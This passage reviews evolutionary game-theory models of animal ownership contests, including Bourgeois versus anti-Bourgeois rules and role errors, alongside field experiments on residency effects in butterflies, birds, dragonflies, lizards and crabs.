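In both Grafen's argument and this model, floaters can't breed. Varga, Garay and colleagues (2020), in *A temporal model of territorial defence with antagonistic interactions*, added "nomads", which never try to get a territory, flee from owners and avoid the costs of competing. Some male side-blotched lizards behave similarly. Orange-throated males control large territories, while yellow-throated males never hold one and mate with females on the territories of others. In their model, depending on the conditions, a population may consist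 of nomads, territorial individuals or both, and sometimes all three outcomes are possible from different starting points.

Another way to make a living reduces the number of desperados, but it doesn't make the remaining competitors respect owners. Varga and colleagues assume that territorial individuals without a territory always fight for one. They also note that an animal can give up a piece of food because it may find another that nobody contests, but it is unlikely to find an uncontested territory.

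Floaters may also want only part of what an owner has. In Hinsch and Komdeur's *Punish the thief* (2017), an intruder can steal from an owner or look for food elsewhere. Suppose that an owner loses 3 units of food to a thief if it does nothing. If it defends itself, it loses 2 to the thief and the equivalent of another 2 by defending, so it is worse off if thieves don't know which owners will defend. But if they do know, and try to steal from an aggressive owner 25% of the time instead of 50%, its average loss per potential theft is 1 unit, compared with 1.5 for a passive owner.

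Thieves benefit from avoiding aggressive owners only if owners differ in aggressiveness. As thieves become more cautious, owners gain more from being aggressive. Caution and aggression can reinforce each other until defence deters thieves, even though it doesn't reduce what a thief takes on any one visit. Hinsch and Komdeur limit this result to things that rivals can share, such as a carcass, and exclude the defence of whole territories. Their thieves, unlike desperados, can also go elsewhere.

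How long contests last can also change which behaviour is stable. Cressman and Křivan (2018), in *Bimatrix games that include interaction times alter the evolutionary outcome*, calculated payoffs per unit of time instead of per contest. If two Doves settle a dispute in one minute, each gets V/2 per minute on average. If a Hawk needs three minutes to drive off a Dove, it gets V/3 per minute. So a population of Doves can be stable if driving a rival off takes more than twice as long as settling peacefully. Mixtures of Hawks and Doves in both roles can also be stable, which is impossible when all contests last equally long. But everyone fighting is still an equilibrium whenever V exceeds C, so contest length doesn't remove Grafen's problem.

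### What is left of the ownership rule

Inequality matters even when everyone owns something. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) describes a strategy called Restraint With Retaliation in a game between equally strong rivals that already hold different amounts of a resource. The strategy is stable if the ratio between their holdings is fairly low, but not if it is high enough.

Grafen's argument applies where vacancies are rare, and Kokko and colleagues showed that fighting can make vacancies easier to find by killing enough floaters that waiting becomes worthwhile for the rest. They did not show that desperate floaters will respect owners, since their model also predicts constant challenges when vacancies remain scarce and losing is unlikely to be fatal. The partial respect in their model also avoids a difficulty that Grafen saw in the Bourgeois strategy. If intruders always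 retreat, their only reason to approach an owner is to find out whether anyone is there, whereas floaters that sometimes fight have another reason to approach.

Grafen thought that ownership could still settle disputes that matter little to the animals involved. Male lions may respect another male's possession of a female in heat, because each dispute concerns one female among many. Speckled wood butterflies defend patches of sunlight on the forest floor. A patch may disappear within two hours, new ones keep appearing, and some mating probably happens elsewhere, so a butterfly that leaves loses little. But Grafen expected an animal that needs a particular territory to breed at all to fight seriously, even at the risk of injury or death.

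## Why is the opposite rule, where the intruder wins, so rare?

The hawk-dove game and Kokko and colleagues' model both allow the opposite rule, anti-Bourgeois, though it rarely evolved in Kokko and colleagues' model. According to *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (2021), the rule is almost nonexistent in nature, and the hawk-dove game cannot explain why unless owners and intruders also differ in some other way, such as how much they value the property.

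### Winners that have to give way in turn

Maynard Smith argued that the opposite rule is rare because it doesn't settle a contest for good. An intruder that takes over a territory becomes its owner, so at the next meeting it has to give way to the animal it displaced. Two rivals that kept meeting would swap places forever, an outcome known as infinite regress. Under the Bourgeois rule, the owner keeps the territory, so one meeting is enough to settle the contest.

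This argument requires that rivals can meet again and swap back, and that swapping reduces their payoffs. The basic hawk-dove game includes neither condition, but Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2014) added both in *Bourgeois versus anti-Bourgeois*. After each meeting, the same two individuals meet again with a fixed probability w. Taking ownership and giving it up each reduce an individual's payoff, as does losing a fight, which also did so in the basic game. The winner gains the value of the resource either at the end of the whole interaction or after each round.

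One study found that infinite regress does not always rule out anti-Bourgeois, the rule where the intruder wins. Bourgeois, where the owner wins, can become the only stable convention, but only once w passes thresholds that depend on how much an animal loses by taking or giving up ownership. If fighting does little harm, repeated meetings can make anti-Bourgeois stable where otherwise only constant fighting would be.

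A simplified version of their game shows how this can happen. Suppose that losing a fight costs C = 10, and that each change of ownership costs 1 to the animal that takes over and 1 to the animal that gives up. The two rules are then stable at the following values of w:

| What the resource is worth | Bourgeois | Anti-Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|
| 4, to whoever holds it after the last meeting | Any w | w below 60% |
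| 12, to whoever holds it after the last meeting | No w | w between 14% and 85% |
| 4, to the holder after every meeting | w below 64% | Any w |

The first row is the case Maynard Smith had in mind. In an anti-Bourgeois population, an intruder that takes over gains the 4 only if the two never meet again, so its average gain is 4(1 − w). It loses 1 by taking over and another 1 if they meet again and it has to give way, so its average loss is 1 + w. Taking over is therefore worthwhile only if 4(1 − w) is more than 1 + w, which means w must be below 60%. Above that, intruders do better not to insist, and the rule breaks down.

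With V = 12 and a single meeting, neither rule holds, because the resource is worth fighting for. Repeated meetings change this for anti-Bourgeois, since an owner that gives way can expect to take the resource back next time. If w is 50%, such an owner can expect 2 in total, compared with −0.5 if it fights. Under Bourgeois, however, an intruder that leaves gets nothing, now or later, while one that fights can expect 0.5.

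In the third row, the resource keeps producing benefits, as a feeding site might. Swapping it back and forth wastes little compared with those benefits, so the opposite rule survives. Bourgeois fails when w is high because an intruder that wins one fight collects the benefits from every later meeting.

Infinite regress is therefore a good explanation only when the same rivals keep meeting, changing places sets the animals back, and the benefit comes late. These conditions may hold in many breeding territories, where an animal has to stay for weeks before it has any offspring. But infinite regress can't fully explain why the opposite rule is rare. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* (Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt, 2014) questioned another simplifying assumption, that rivals always know which of them is the owner.

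### Rules that favour the side with less to gain

If owners usually have a little more to gain than intruders, or win a few more fights, then Bourgeois is a special case of what Maynard Smith and Parker called a common-sense rule, under which the side with the advantage wins. Anti-Bourgeois is then a special case of a paradoxical rule, under which the side with less to gain or less fighting ability wins.

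Paradoxical rules can be stable in theory. In a war of attrition, suppose winning is worth 12 to one rival and 4 to the other. Under the common-sense rule, the rival with less to gain leaves at once, because it has no reason to stay if its opponent will spend more than 4 before giving up. Under the paradoxical rule, the rival with more to gain leaves at once. This is stable only if the rival with less to gain is ready to spend more than 12 on a prize worth 4 to it. It never has to spend that much, because its opponent always leaves.

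But the paradoxical rule has trouble spreading when it is rare. In a population that ignores the difference in what rivals stand to gain, members give up at random, at the rate that makes waiting break even for a prize worth 8, the average of the two values. Their average payoff is zero. Against them, waiting is profitable for a rival that values the prize at 12 and unprofitable for one that values it at 4. A mutant that is willing to lose up to 5 by waiting when it has more to gain, and leaves at once when it has less, averages about +0.9. A mutant that leaves at once when it has more to gain, and is willing to lose up to 13 when it has less, averages about −1.6. So the common-sense rule spreads from a few mutants and the paradoxical one dies out, even though either would be stable if everyone already followed it.

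In the hawk-dove game, a paradoxical rule based on size, where small animals escalate and large ones retreat, can be stable. With V = 4 and C = 10, a large animal that wins 60% of its fights gets an average of −1.6 from each one, so it does better to retreat if small animals always fight. If it wins 80%, it does better to fight, and the rule is unstable. In general, when the larger animal wins with probability x, the paradoxical rule is stable if C/V is greater than x/(1 − x). Injuries must therefore be serious relative to the value of the resource, and size must be a poor guide to who would win.

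Maynard Smith and Parker also modelled animals that sometimes misjudge their rivals. The animals come in two equally common sizes, and each estimates whether its rival is larger, smaller or the same size. The estimate is right two thirds of the time. If the larger animal always wins a fight, no paradoxical rule is stable. If it wins only two thirds of its fights, the paradoxical rule is stable when C is between about 2.3 and 18 times V. With perfect judgement, C would only have to be more than twice V.

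Their paper contradicts itself on whether a paradoxical rule can exist when animals judge size accurately. According to one passage it cannot, but the closing discussion lists accurate judgement among the conditions that favour such a rule. The equations support the discussion. Mistakes make the paradoxical rule harder to maintain, because two animals that each believe themselves the smaller will both escalate.

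The proof that the common-sense rule evolves from a population that ignores the difference between contestants covers only differences in payoff, but similar reasoning applies to strength. Suppose that everyone escalates 40% of the time regardless of size, and that the larger animal wins 60% of fights. Displaying then averages 1.2 for either animal, while escalating averages 1.76 for a large animal and 0.64 for a small one. Large animals therefore start to escalate more and small ones less, and the population moves towards the common-sense rule.

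If ownership brings even a slight advantage, this argument explains why populations that start by ignoring ownership rarely end up with the opposite rule. In a population that already followed the opposite rule, a small advantage for owners would not be enough to overturn it.

### When individuals choose whom to meet

In all these models, rivals meet at random. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018) lets them choose their opponents, and the opposite rule becomes the usual outcome.

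In their simulations, each individual visits one other per round, and the two play a game of the hawk-dove type as host and visitor instead of owner and intruder. Payoffs run from 0, when both play Hawk, to 1 for a Hawk that meets a Dove. On this scale, a Dove in the example with V = 4 and C = 10 would get 0.43 against a Hawk and 0.71 against another Dove.

Individuals learn by reinforcement, repeating what has worked before. Each one has separate weights for playing Hawk or Dove as a host, for playing Hawk or Dove as a visitor, and for visiting each of the other individuals. The higher an option's weight, the more often the individual chooses it. After each interaction, it adds the payoff to the weight of the option it chose, and older weights fade by, for example, 1%.

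Suppose one individual in a group of 20 plays Hawk on its first visit and the host plays Dove. The visitor receives 1, so the chance that it will play Hawk on its next visit rises from 50% to 67%, and the chance that it will return to the same host rises from 5% to 10%. The host also learns from what it received, but it can't choose who visits it.

Foley and colleagues ran such simulations for a million rounds across the whole range of possible payoffs. When individuals chose whom to visit at random, Bourgeois and its opposite each emerged about half the time, as the basic theory predicts. When they learned whom to visit and occasionally made random errors, the opposite rule was by far the most common outcome. It remained common unless the payoffs strongly favoured Bourgeois. Populations of 20 and 2,000 gave similar results.

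Visitors seek out hosts that yield. A host that happens to play Dove early on attracts more visitors, who learn to play Hawk when they visit it. The host learns to play Dove at home, since it does better by yielding than by fighting them. The network can then look like a wheel, with a yielding host at the hub and aggressive visitors around it. If two such hubs find each other, each learns to play Hawk as a visitor while still playing Dove as a host. Both then follow the complete opposite rule, and the rest of the population soon adopts it. A host that defends itself drives its visitors elsewhere, and because hosts learn only from visits, its defence spreads slowly.

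Foley and colleagues call the result a host-guest norm and suggest that it may explain why such customs are common among people. They also conclude that territorial behaviour must be widespread because territories are valuable in themselves. A convention that served only to avoid fights would usually favour the visitor.

That conclusion is stronger than the model can support. Hosts in the model never lose their homes. A visitor that wins gets the larger payoff but does not become the owner, so there is no infinite regress. In the next round it is back at its own place, where it receives visitors itself. Foley and colleagues point out that the model also assumes that no animal dies or loses every chance to mate by yielding. The model therefore applies to disputes over small things, not to territories that an animal needs for breeding.

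The host-guest norm may nevertheless be robust where it applies. A follow-up, *Avoiding the bullies* (2021), gave higher-ranking individuals an extra reward when two Hawks clash. When individuals met at random, the norm survived considerable inequality but disappeared once inequality was high enough, leaving a population of pure Hawks and pure Doves. When they could choose whom to meet, it survived any degree of inequality, because others stopped visiting the bullies.

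### Hume on property

These results bear on the Scottish philosopher David Hume's account of where property comes from. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that property rests on a convention. Each person sees that it is in his interest to leave others in possession of their goods, provided they do the same for him. People need no explicit promise for this, just as two men can row a boat together without one.

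In Foley and colleagues' simulations, learners reach stable conventions without making agreements or having beliefs about each other, which supports Hume. But Hume also assumed that people would agree on stable possession. In the simulations, individuals who can choose whom they interact with mostly settle on the opposite rule, where the intruder wins.

Hume thought the convention favours whoever already has the thing mainly because the imagination connects an object with the person who holds it. People could then settle on possession even if neither rule gave higher payoffs, because it is the rule that comes to mind. The simulated learners have no such associations, so their behaviour shows that the payoffs alone don't favour possession, but it leaves open whether human psychology does.

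Hume also thought that people need rules of property only because goods are scarce, since nobody has a reason to mark off what is his when there is plenty for everyone. The host-guest norm is not a counterexample, because it emerges in a model without severe scarcity. Grafen's argument is a harder problem for Hume, because the scarcity that gives owners a reason to want the convention also makes those who own nothing more willing to break it.

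### Do intruders ever win by convention?

The standard example of this rule in nature is *Oecobius civitas*, a small Mexican spider that lives in groups on the undersides of rocks. The biologist J. Wesley Burgess described it in *Scientific American* in 1976. When something drives one of these spiders out of its hiding place, it runs across the rock and may enter another spider's. The resident doesn't attack but runs out to look for a new hiding place, perhaps displacing a third spider, and within seconds much of the group may have changed places.

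This looks like infinite regress, but the chain ends when a spider finds a vacant crevice. These spiders lose little by moving because a resident can quickly replace its refuge. Theory allows the opposite rule to last in such situations.

The spiders are weak evidence for the opposite rule. The case rests on a short description in a magazine for general readers, and it begins with a disturbance instead of a dispute. A resident might leave because the intruder is larger, or because any sudden arrival signals danger, in which case it would also run from a beetle. To show that the spiders follow the opposite rule, somebody would have to repeat Kummer's baboon experiment with them. If each of two spiders gave way when it was the resident and took over when it was the intruder, differences in size or strength could not explain the result.

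An intruder's win after a struggle doesn't count as an example of the opposite rule either. The intruder is breaking the Bourgeois rule, but an owner following the opposite rule would not resist. A male dung fly, for example, sometimes takes a female from the male already holding her, but Maynard Smith and Parker report that this happens in the longer struggles, while most attacks end within seconds in the owner's favour. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt say that evidence of owners giving up their property without any conflict is rare at best.

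## Why do residents usually win in nature?

Animals that arrived first win contests very often, a pattern biologists call the prior-residence effect. Kokko and colleagues listed about a hundred tests of it, on species from sea urchins to elephant seals. Conventions that favour the intruder are almost unknown in nature. Besides the Mexican spider, Kokko and colleagues knew of only one species in which intruders regularly attack and residents retreat, a fish called the goldeye, and that evidence came from captive fish.

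Residents would usually win in a population that follows the Bourgeois strategy, but there are other possible causes. Residents may be stronger, because strong animals win places and keep them. They may have more to gain, for example because they have already done the work of settling in. They may know the place better. Holding a place may also make an animal a better fighter, as when a butterfly warms up in a patch of sunlight or a crab fights from inside its burrow.

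Experimenters can try to separate these explanations by swapping the roles of two rivals, by removing a resident and releasing it once a replacement has moved in, or by pairing rivals of equal strength. The explanations predict the following results:

| Why residents win | Two rivals swap roles | A resident returns to find a replacement | Rivals are equally strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arbitrary rule** | Whoever is resident wins each time | The replacement wins, however short its stay | The resident wins, usually at once |
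| **Residents are stronger** | The same individual wins both times | The original resident wins | Each wins half of the time |
| **Residents have more to gain** | Whoever is resident wins, after a long enough stay | The replacement's chances rise with its stay | The resident wins, sometimes after a long fight |
| **Residents know the place better** | Whoever is resident wins, after time to learn | The original resident wins until the replacement has learned the place | The resident wins, after time to learn |
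| **Holding the place gives strength** | Whoever is resident wins while the advantage lasts | The replacement wins if the original resident lost its advantage while away | The resident wins, unless the experimenter removes the advantage |

Several of these predictions are the same, so no single experiment can separate all the explanations. The most useful clue is time. An arbitrary rule gives a new resident its full advantage immediately, while knowledge and investment take time to build up. (The prediction for a returning resident also assumes that both rivals regard the animal now in possession as the owner. If each believes that it is the owner, both will escalate.)

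### The speckled wood butterfly

Nick Davies came to the best-known test of the arbitrary rule by accident. In the summer of 1976, he had just finished a doctorate at Oxford on pied wagtails, small birds that defend territories along rivers. He wanted to test whether a newcomer becomes harder to evict the longer it stays, but the wagtails were too hard to catch. He then noticed butterflies spiralling in the sunny patches of Wytham Woods. *Revisiting Davies 1978* (Sridhar, 2018) interviews him about the study that followed.

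Davies marked several hundred speckled wood butterflies and watched them for about five weeks. A male would perch in a patch of sunlight and fly up to inspect whatever passed. The patch moved with the sun, and one male followed his patch for 20 or 30 metres in a day. Other males searched for females in the treetops and sometimes came down into an occupied patch. The owner and the visitor would circle each other for a few seconds, and the visitor would leave.

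When Davies removed an owner, a newcomer settled in the sunspot every time and began to defend it, so the owners had been keeping others out. He then released the original owner, and the newcomer won every time, even if it had held the sunspot for only a minute or two and the other had held it for hours. When Davies released captured owners onto empty sunspots, they quickly settled again, which suggested that capture had not disabled them.

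These results match the arbitrary rule and are the opposite of what the strength explanation predicts. They also contradicted Davies's expectation that a longer stay would matter. He published them in 1978 under the subtitle "the resident always wins", and theorists used them as an example of a contest settled by an uncorrelated asymmetry.

But Davies's control showed only that a captured male could take over an empty sunspot, not that he could fight as well as before. A male in a net may cool down while his replacement sits in the sun. Stutt and Willmer argued in 1998 that body temperature might decide these contests, and Kokko and colleagues cite their paper as a case of residency itself making an animal stronger. Davies had not considered temperature, because the males in the treetops were in warm sunshine too. He told Sridhar that later studies had cast doubt on the idea.

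Disputes between speckled wood butterflies can last longer than a few seconds. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed males fighting over sunspots. The fights averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days and became shorter later. Field observations that Leimar and McNamara describe also contradict the result of Davies's removal experiment. When an owner left his sunspot for a while and another male moved in, the owner usually won it back after a contest in the air. He had not been netted, so capture could not have weakened him.

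Davies thinks the supply of sunspots explains much of the difference. In his wood, sunspots often fell vacant, and most treetop males eventually got one. The sunspots were "almost like seats on a bus" and not worth a fight. Where sunspots are scarcer, contests last longer and may test how well each male flies.

In *Residency effects in animal contests*, Kemp and Wiklund (2004) tested the species again in controlled experiments and concluded that residency is not an arbitrary cue for these butterflies. According to Kokko and colleagues, the males always began to fight immediately, and the evidence suggested that the more aggressive males end up as residents. Owners would then usually win because the more aggressive males had become owners.

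### What makes a butterfly win?

If stronger males become residents, some measurable trait should make them stronger. Size and age don't seem to matter. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, released two male speckled woods at a time into a large outdoor cage with one big sunspot. One male took the sunspot after a few contests. In 127 trials, neither body mass nor age predicted which male won it, and the loser never displaced the winner afterwards. Since neither male was there first, the experiment tested what makes a male a resident but not whether residency then helps him.

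Behaviour predicts the winner somewhat better. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* used males that had never fought before and found that the more active ones were more likely to win, while boldness, body form and age had little influence. Motivation matters too. Leimar and McNamara describe another cage experiment in which males that had recently met females near a territory persisted for longer and won more often. Meeting females there gives a male reason to value the territory more.

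In other butterflies, owners are not consistently larger or fatter than intruders. *Agonistic display or courtship behavior*, a review of butterfly contests, lists species in which owners are larger, one in which they are smaller, and several in which there is no difference. Owners have more fat than intruders in one species and less in another. If strength decides these contests, the kind of strength that matters varies between species.

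Bergman and colleagues also measured how much a sunspot helps a male mate by releasing a virgin female into the cage. Residents got 82 of the 127 matings, about 1.8 times as many as the losers. Their advantage came from the big sunspot. When a male found the female there, the resident mated with her in 48 of 54 cases, compared with 14 of 31 elsewhere. Females rejected residents and losers about equally often. A male without a sunspot therefore still has a reasonable chance of mating, which Bergman and colleagues suggest is why males don't fight to the death as Grafen's desperados would.

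That does not explain why an intruder would leave within seconds. *Uncertainty about flying conspecifics causes territorial contests of the Old World swallowtail* points out that butterflies have no weapons that could injure a rival, so biologists usually treat their contests as wars of attrition. An intruder then risks only time and energy by staying longer. An arbitrary rule could still work, but only if owners were ready to keep flying for longer than the sunspot is worth. A simpler explanation is that the difference between one sunspot and the next in Davies's wood was small.

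A few researchers doubt that these flights are contests in the usual sense. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* proposes that the more attractive a male finds another male as a possible mate, the longer he chases him, and that the male that breaks off the chase only appears to have lost. The paper applies this idea to an experiment in which speckled wood males with a red mark won more often than males with a green one. Davies had marked his butterflies in several colours but never checked whether the colours affected who won, which he now regrets.

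He also thinks that he accepted the arbitrary rule too quickly, and a textbook note from Oxford University Press, *Male speckled wood butterflies fighting*, describes the claim that the resident always wins as rejected. But Bergman and colleagues still called residency the best predictor of who wins butterfly contests. The later experiments undermined the claim that residents win solely because they were there first.

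### Removing residents in other species

Great tits showed the result that Davies had expected from his wagtails. Krebs (1982), in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, removed pairs from their territories, waited for new pairs to move in, and released the originals. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to win, and after several days they won 90% of the time. The fights were longer and more physical than ordinary disputes between residents and intruders. As the replacements' stay lengthened, the fights became more intense and then milder again.

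If an arbitrary rule had decided the contests, the replacements would have had the advantage at once, and if strength had decided them, the length of the replacements' stay should have made little difference. Krebs concluded that residents have more to gain. He suggested that a newcomer has to spend more on defending the territory against its neighbours than an established owner does, so the territory is worth less to the newcomer at first and more as relations with the neighbours settle down. This would also explain why fights were fiercest after stays of intermediate length, when the two pairs would have valued the territory about equally.

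A speckled wood butterfly can't build up an advantage like this, because its territory moves across the forest floor all day. Davies had suggested something similar in 1978. An animal that can't get to know a place might have to settle disputes by who arrived first, while a bird on a fixed territory can rely on what it has learned about the place.

Contests in the dragonfly *Macrothemis imitans* are more like those of Davies's butterflies. Mourão and Peixoto (2014, *Do morphological and physiological characteristics of males of the dragonfly Macrothemis imitans*) observed 31 territorial males along a stream in Brazil, then removed them and observed the 31 males that took their places. The original residents won all 99 of their disputes with intruders, and the replacements won all 81 of theirs. The two groups did not differ reliably in wing area, weight, fat or muscle.

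The replacements won all their disputes soon after arriving, in fights that lasted only about ten seconds. If owners won because the best males had become owners, the replacements should have lost at least some. But Mourão and Peixoto never released an original resident to face his replacement, so they did not test which of them would have won. Some intruders may also have been looking for an empty territory, as Grafen suggested, and would have left no matter who was there. Mourão and Peixoto thought that owners might be more motivated, which is plausible because all ten matings they saw went to males with territories.

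### Giving an animal a home

An experimenter who chooses which animals become residents can rule out the possibility that residents win because they were stronger to begin with. Kummer's experiment with hamadryas baboons did this most neatly, because the same two males swapped roles and whichever was the resident won. But each female may have come to prefer the male she met first, which would have made her harder for the other male to take.

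*The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome* (2012) reports an experiment that varied size and residency separately in tawny dragons, an Australian lizard. Umbers, Osborne and Keogh kept 24 males in outdoor enclosures for months, and then staged 60 contests, 12 of each type. In three of the five types, a resident faced an intruder that was larger, smaller or the same size. In the other two, both lizards were away from home, and they were either matched for size or not. Every lizard took part in every type of contest. The lizards waited in the shade beforehand so that their body temperatures would be the same.

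Other things being equal, being the larger lizard multiplied the odds of winning by about 18, being the resident by about 8, and starting the fight by about 8. These figures are rough because they come from only 60 contests. Residents started more fights, but larger lizards did not. Smaller residents usually beat larger intruders, even though size had the largest effect, because they were at home and often attacked first.

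Because every lizard was sometimes the resident, residents could not have been better fighters to begin with. Umbers and colleagues also ruled out an arbitrary rule because contests often escalated to wrestling. That argument is weakened by their own description of the experiment, in which most contests ended without physical fighting. But the contests lasted 12.6 minutes on average, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that intruders leave at once. The remaining explanations are that residents knew the enclosure better or were more willing to fight for it.

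A more recent experiment shows that the resident's advantage also depends on the number of rivals. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Intruder Density on Territoriality and Dominance*, formed groups of male swimming crabs that differed in width by less than 5%. They gave one randomly chosen crab from each group its own tank with a shelter and some clams for 24 hours, then added one, three or seven intruders for an hour. They counted a crab as having the resident's advantage if it won six bouts in a row and lost none in the next ten minutes.

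Residents showed this advantage more often against one or three intruders than against seven. An advantage that came only from arriving first should not depend on how many others arrive later. Zhu and colleagues suggest that defending a territory gets harder as the number of intruders rises, until a large one is no longer worth holding. Still, most residents in the groups of eight reached the top of the hierarchy, and fights clustered around the shelter. The crabs behaved as if they valued the shelter, and they gave up some of the space around it.

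### Winning is not the same as being respected

How often residents win can depend on what counts as winning. For *Residency in white-eared hummingbirds (Hylocharis leucotis) and its effect in territorial contest resolution*, Mendiola-Islas, Lara and colleagues (2016) watched 20 male white-eared hummingbirds defend patches of flowers in a Mexican forest for 160 hours in total. Residents always won in the sense that no owner lost his territory. But intruders came 197 times, and owners chased only 50% of those of their own species and 37% of those of two larger species, one of which weighs about twice as much as the white-eared hummingbird. The larger birds usually fed on the owner's flowers anyway. Both larger species travel between patches of flowers, so they probably wanted food, not the territory.

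Kokko and colleagues found a more basic problem throughout the literature. The hawk-dove game is about whether an animal is willing to fight, but most experiments record who wins. Strong owners can win most fights even if no animal respects ownership. They interpret Kemp and Wiklund's experiments this way because every contest began immediately.

Leaving out contests that never became fights can make respect for ownership look much weaker than it is. A 1994 study of mouthbrooding fish, for example, excluded the 95% of cases in which the intruder simply retreated. But counting every retreat overstates respect for ownership, since some of the animals that leave never meant to challenge the owner.

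Kokko and colleagues proposed a standard test to separate the effect of residency from that of strength. The experimenter stages contests between residents and intruders that differ in strength by varying amounts, then uses logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from measured differences, to find the intruder's chance of winning at each difference in strength. If residency has no effect, an intruder exactly as strong as the resident wins 50% of the time. If it wins only 20% of the time, residency accounts for the difference of 30 percentage points.

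The experimenter should also measure willingness to fight, for example by recording who attacks first. Kokko and colleagues expect residency to affect this more than it affects who wins, because a strong intruder may rarely start a fight but often win one. Consistent with this, owners in two species of crayfish start most fights even when they are smaller. The lizards behaved similarly, but Umbers and colleagues counted the lizard with the higher aggression score as the winner, so their measure of winning partly reflected willingness to fight.

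The test works only if the experimenter can measure strength, which nobody has done well for the speckled wood. It also can't show why a resident has an advantage over an equally strong intruder. The curve would be the same whether the resident follows an arbitrary rule, values the place more or knows it better. To separate these explanations, the experimenter would also have to vary how long the resident has held the place, as Krebs did.

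### Different resources, different reasons

Most studies that compare strength and residency find that strength has a greater effect on who wins. According to Kokko and colleagues, the evidence for a strong residency effect comes mostly from cases where rivals are about the same size, strong animals have become the residents, or residency itself gives an advantage in fighting.

Residents' physical advantage is clearest in fights over burrows and shelters. Sand gobies, signal crayfish and fiddler crabs all fight from a better position when they hold the burrow. The difficulty of dislodging them is enough to explain why rivals give up, without assuming a convention that owners win. The advantage should disappear if the two animals meet in the open.

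For territories that an animal keeps for weeks, investment and knowledge explain more of residents' success. The best evidence comes from great tits, and Kokko and colleagues also list the pied flycatcher and the European robin as species in which owners may value the territory more. This advantage builds up over time, and a rival can acquire it by staying. Where many males compete repeatedly for a few good sites, strong or aggressive ones tend to collect there. Kokko and colleagues' examples are the red-shouldered widowbird, the carpenter frog, and the speckled wood in Kemp and Wiklund's experiments.

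An arbitrary rule remains most plausible for things that are easy to replace and quick to learn, such as a sunspot in a wood full of sunspots or a perch on a stream. The dragonflies fit such a rule well, but the experiment on them did not rule out a quick rise in motivation. The baboons are the best evidence that a rule can also protect something more valuable. A male keeps a female for a long time, but fights between baboons can cause serious wounds, so the harm from losing could still exceed what the intruder would gain.

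Even where owners are stronger or more motivated, a convention of respecting ownership may still exist. The population may have adopted the convention first, and the differences may only have reinforced it, as in Kokko and colleagues' model. They suggest comparing related species, while accounting for their evolutionary relationships, to find out whether the convention or the differences came first.

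## What happens when both rivals believe they are the owner?

Respect for ownership can prevent a fight only if the rivals agree on which of them is the owner. A role error is a contestant's mistaken belief about whether it is the owner or the intruder. An owner may leave to feed or mate, and a newcomer may settle in the empty place. When the first animal returns, each has some reason to regard itself as the owner, and if both follow the Bourgeois rule, both escalate.

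### How many mistakes the rule can survive

Suppose each contestant mistakes its role with probability e, independently of its rival, and plays Bourgeois according to the role it believes it has. (This calculation is illustrative, not a published result.) Both rivals escalate if the owner is right about its role and the intruder is wrong, which happens in a fraction e(1 − e) of contests. In another e(1 − e), both believe they are the intruder, so both display. In e² of contests, both are wrong, and the intruder takes the resource without a fight.

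Now consider an individual that believes it is the owner. If it is right, its rival escalates only by mistake, with probability e. If it is wrong, its rival is the real owner and escalates with probability 1 − e. Overall, the rival escalates with probability

(1 − e)e + e(1 − e) = 2e(1 − e).

Escalating is better than displaying when the rival escalates with a probability below V/C. An individual that believes it is the owner faces a rival that escalates with probability 2e(1 − e), so it should escalate if this is less than V/C. An individual that believes it is the intruder faces a rival that escalates with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). It should retreat if this is more than V/C, which means that 2e(1 − e) must also be less than 1 − V/C. The Bourgeois rule is stable if both conditions hold.

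With V = 4 and C = 10, the first condition is the stricter one, and it fails when e reaches about 0.28. The rule stops saving anything before that:

| Chance that a contestant mistakes its role | Contests that become fights | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2 |
| 5% | 4.75% | 1.76 |
| 10% | 9% | 1.55 |
| 20% | 16% | 1.2 |
| 27.6% | 20% | 1 |

A population that ignores ownership and escalates 40% of the time also fights in 16% of contests and has an average payoff of 1.2. The rule is therefore no better than having no rule at an error rate of 20%, and worse above that. But the population does not go back to ignoring ownership. An animal that believes it is the owner is still right more often than not, so its rival is more likely than average to back down, and it gains more by escalating than an animal that ignores its role.

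At error rates above 28%, individuals that believe they are the owner do best to escalate only some of the time. At an error rate of 40%, for example, they escalate in 83% of cases, and about 17% of contests become fights. Selten's theorem does not rule out this mixed strategy, because two individuals that both believe they are the owner can meet.

When the prize is more valuable, the rule fails at a much lower error rate. With V = 9 and C = 10, the second condition is the stricter one, and the rule fails at an error rate of about 5%. Above that rate, individuals that believe they are intruders start to fight, because enough of their rivals believe the same and back down.

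The same limits apply to anti-Bourgeois, the rule under which the intruder wins. If owners and intruders are equally likely to be mistaken, errors in the hawk-dove game make both rules less useful but favour neither.

### Mistakes in a waiting contest

In a war of attrition, where rivals compete by waiting, mistakes about which rival has more to gain can determine which rule is stable. Hammerstein and Parker (1981), in *The asymmetric war of attrition*, analysed contests in which rivals occasionally make this mistake. Without mistakes, the paradoxical rule, under which the rival with more to gain leaves at once, can be stable because the other rival never has to wait.

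Suppose winning is worth 12 to one rival and 4 to the other, and each is wrong 5% of the time about which rival it is. Under the common-sense rule, the rival that believes it has less to gain leaves early. In 4.75% of contests, however, both believe they have more to gain, so neither leaves early. One is wrong, but neither knows which, so the prize is worth 8 to each on average. They wait as in an ordinary war of attrition over a prize of 8, and each gives up at a rate of 1/8 per unit of cost.

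A rival that believes it has less to gain doesn't leave immediately, because its opponent sometimes believes the same and may leave first. It waits for a random time and leaves before it has spent 0.8. An opponent that is still there by then must believe it has more to gain, and will give up at a rate of 1/8 per unit spent. The prize is worth only about 4 to the rival with less to gain, so each further unit it spent would bring back about half a unit on average. This makes leaving the better choice and the rule stable.

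The same reasoning applies to the paradoxical rule, with the positions reversed. The rival that is supposed to leave believes it has more to gain. Its opponent again gives up at a rate of 1/8, because rivals in a long contest still value the prize at 8 on average. But the prize is worth about 12 to the rival that is supposed to leave, so each unit it puts into the contest returns about 1.5. It therefore does better to stay, and the paradoxical rule breaks down.

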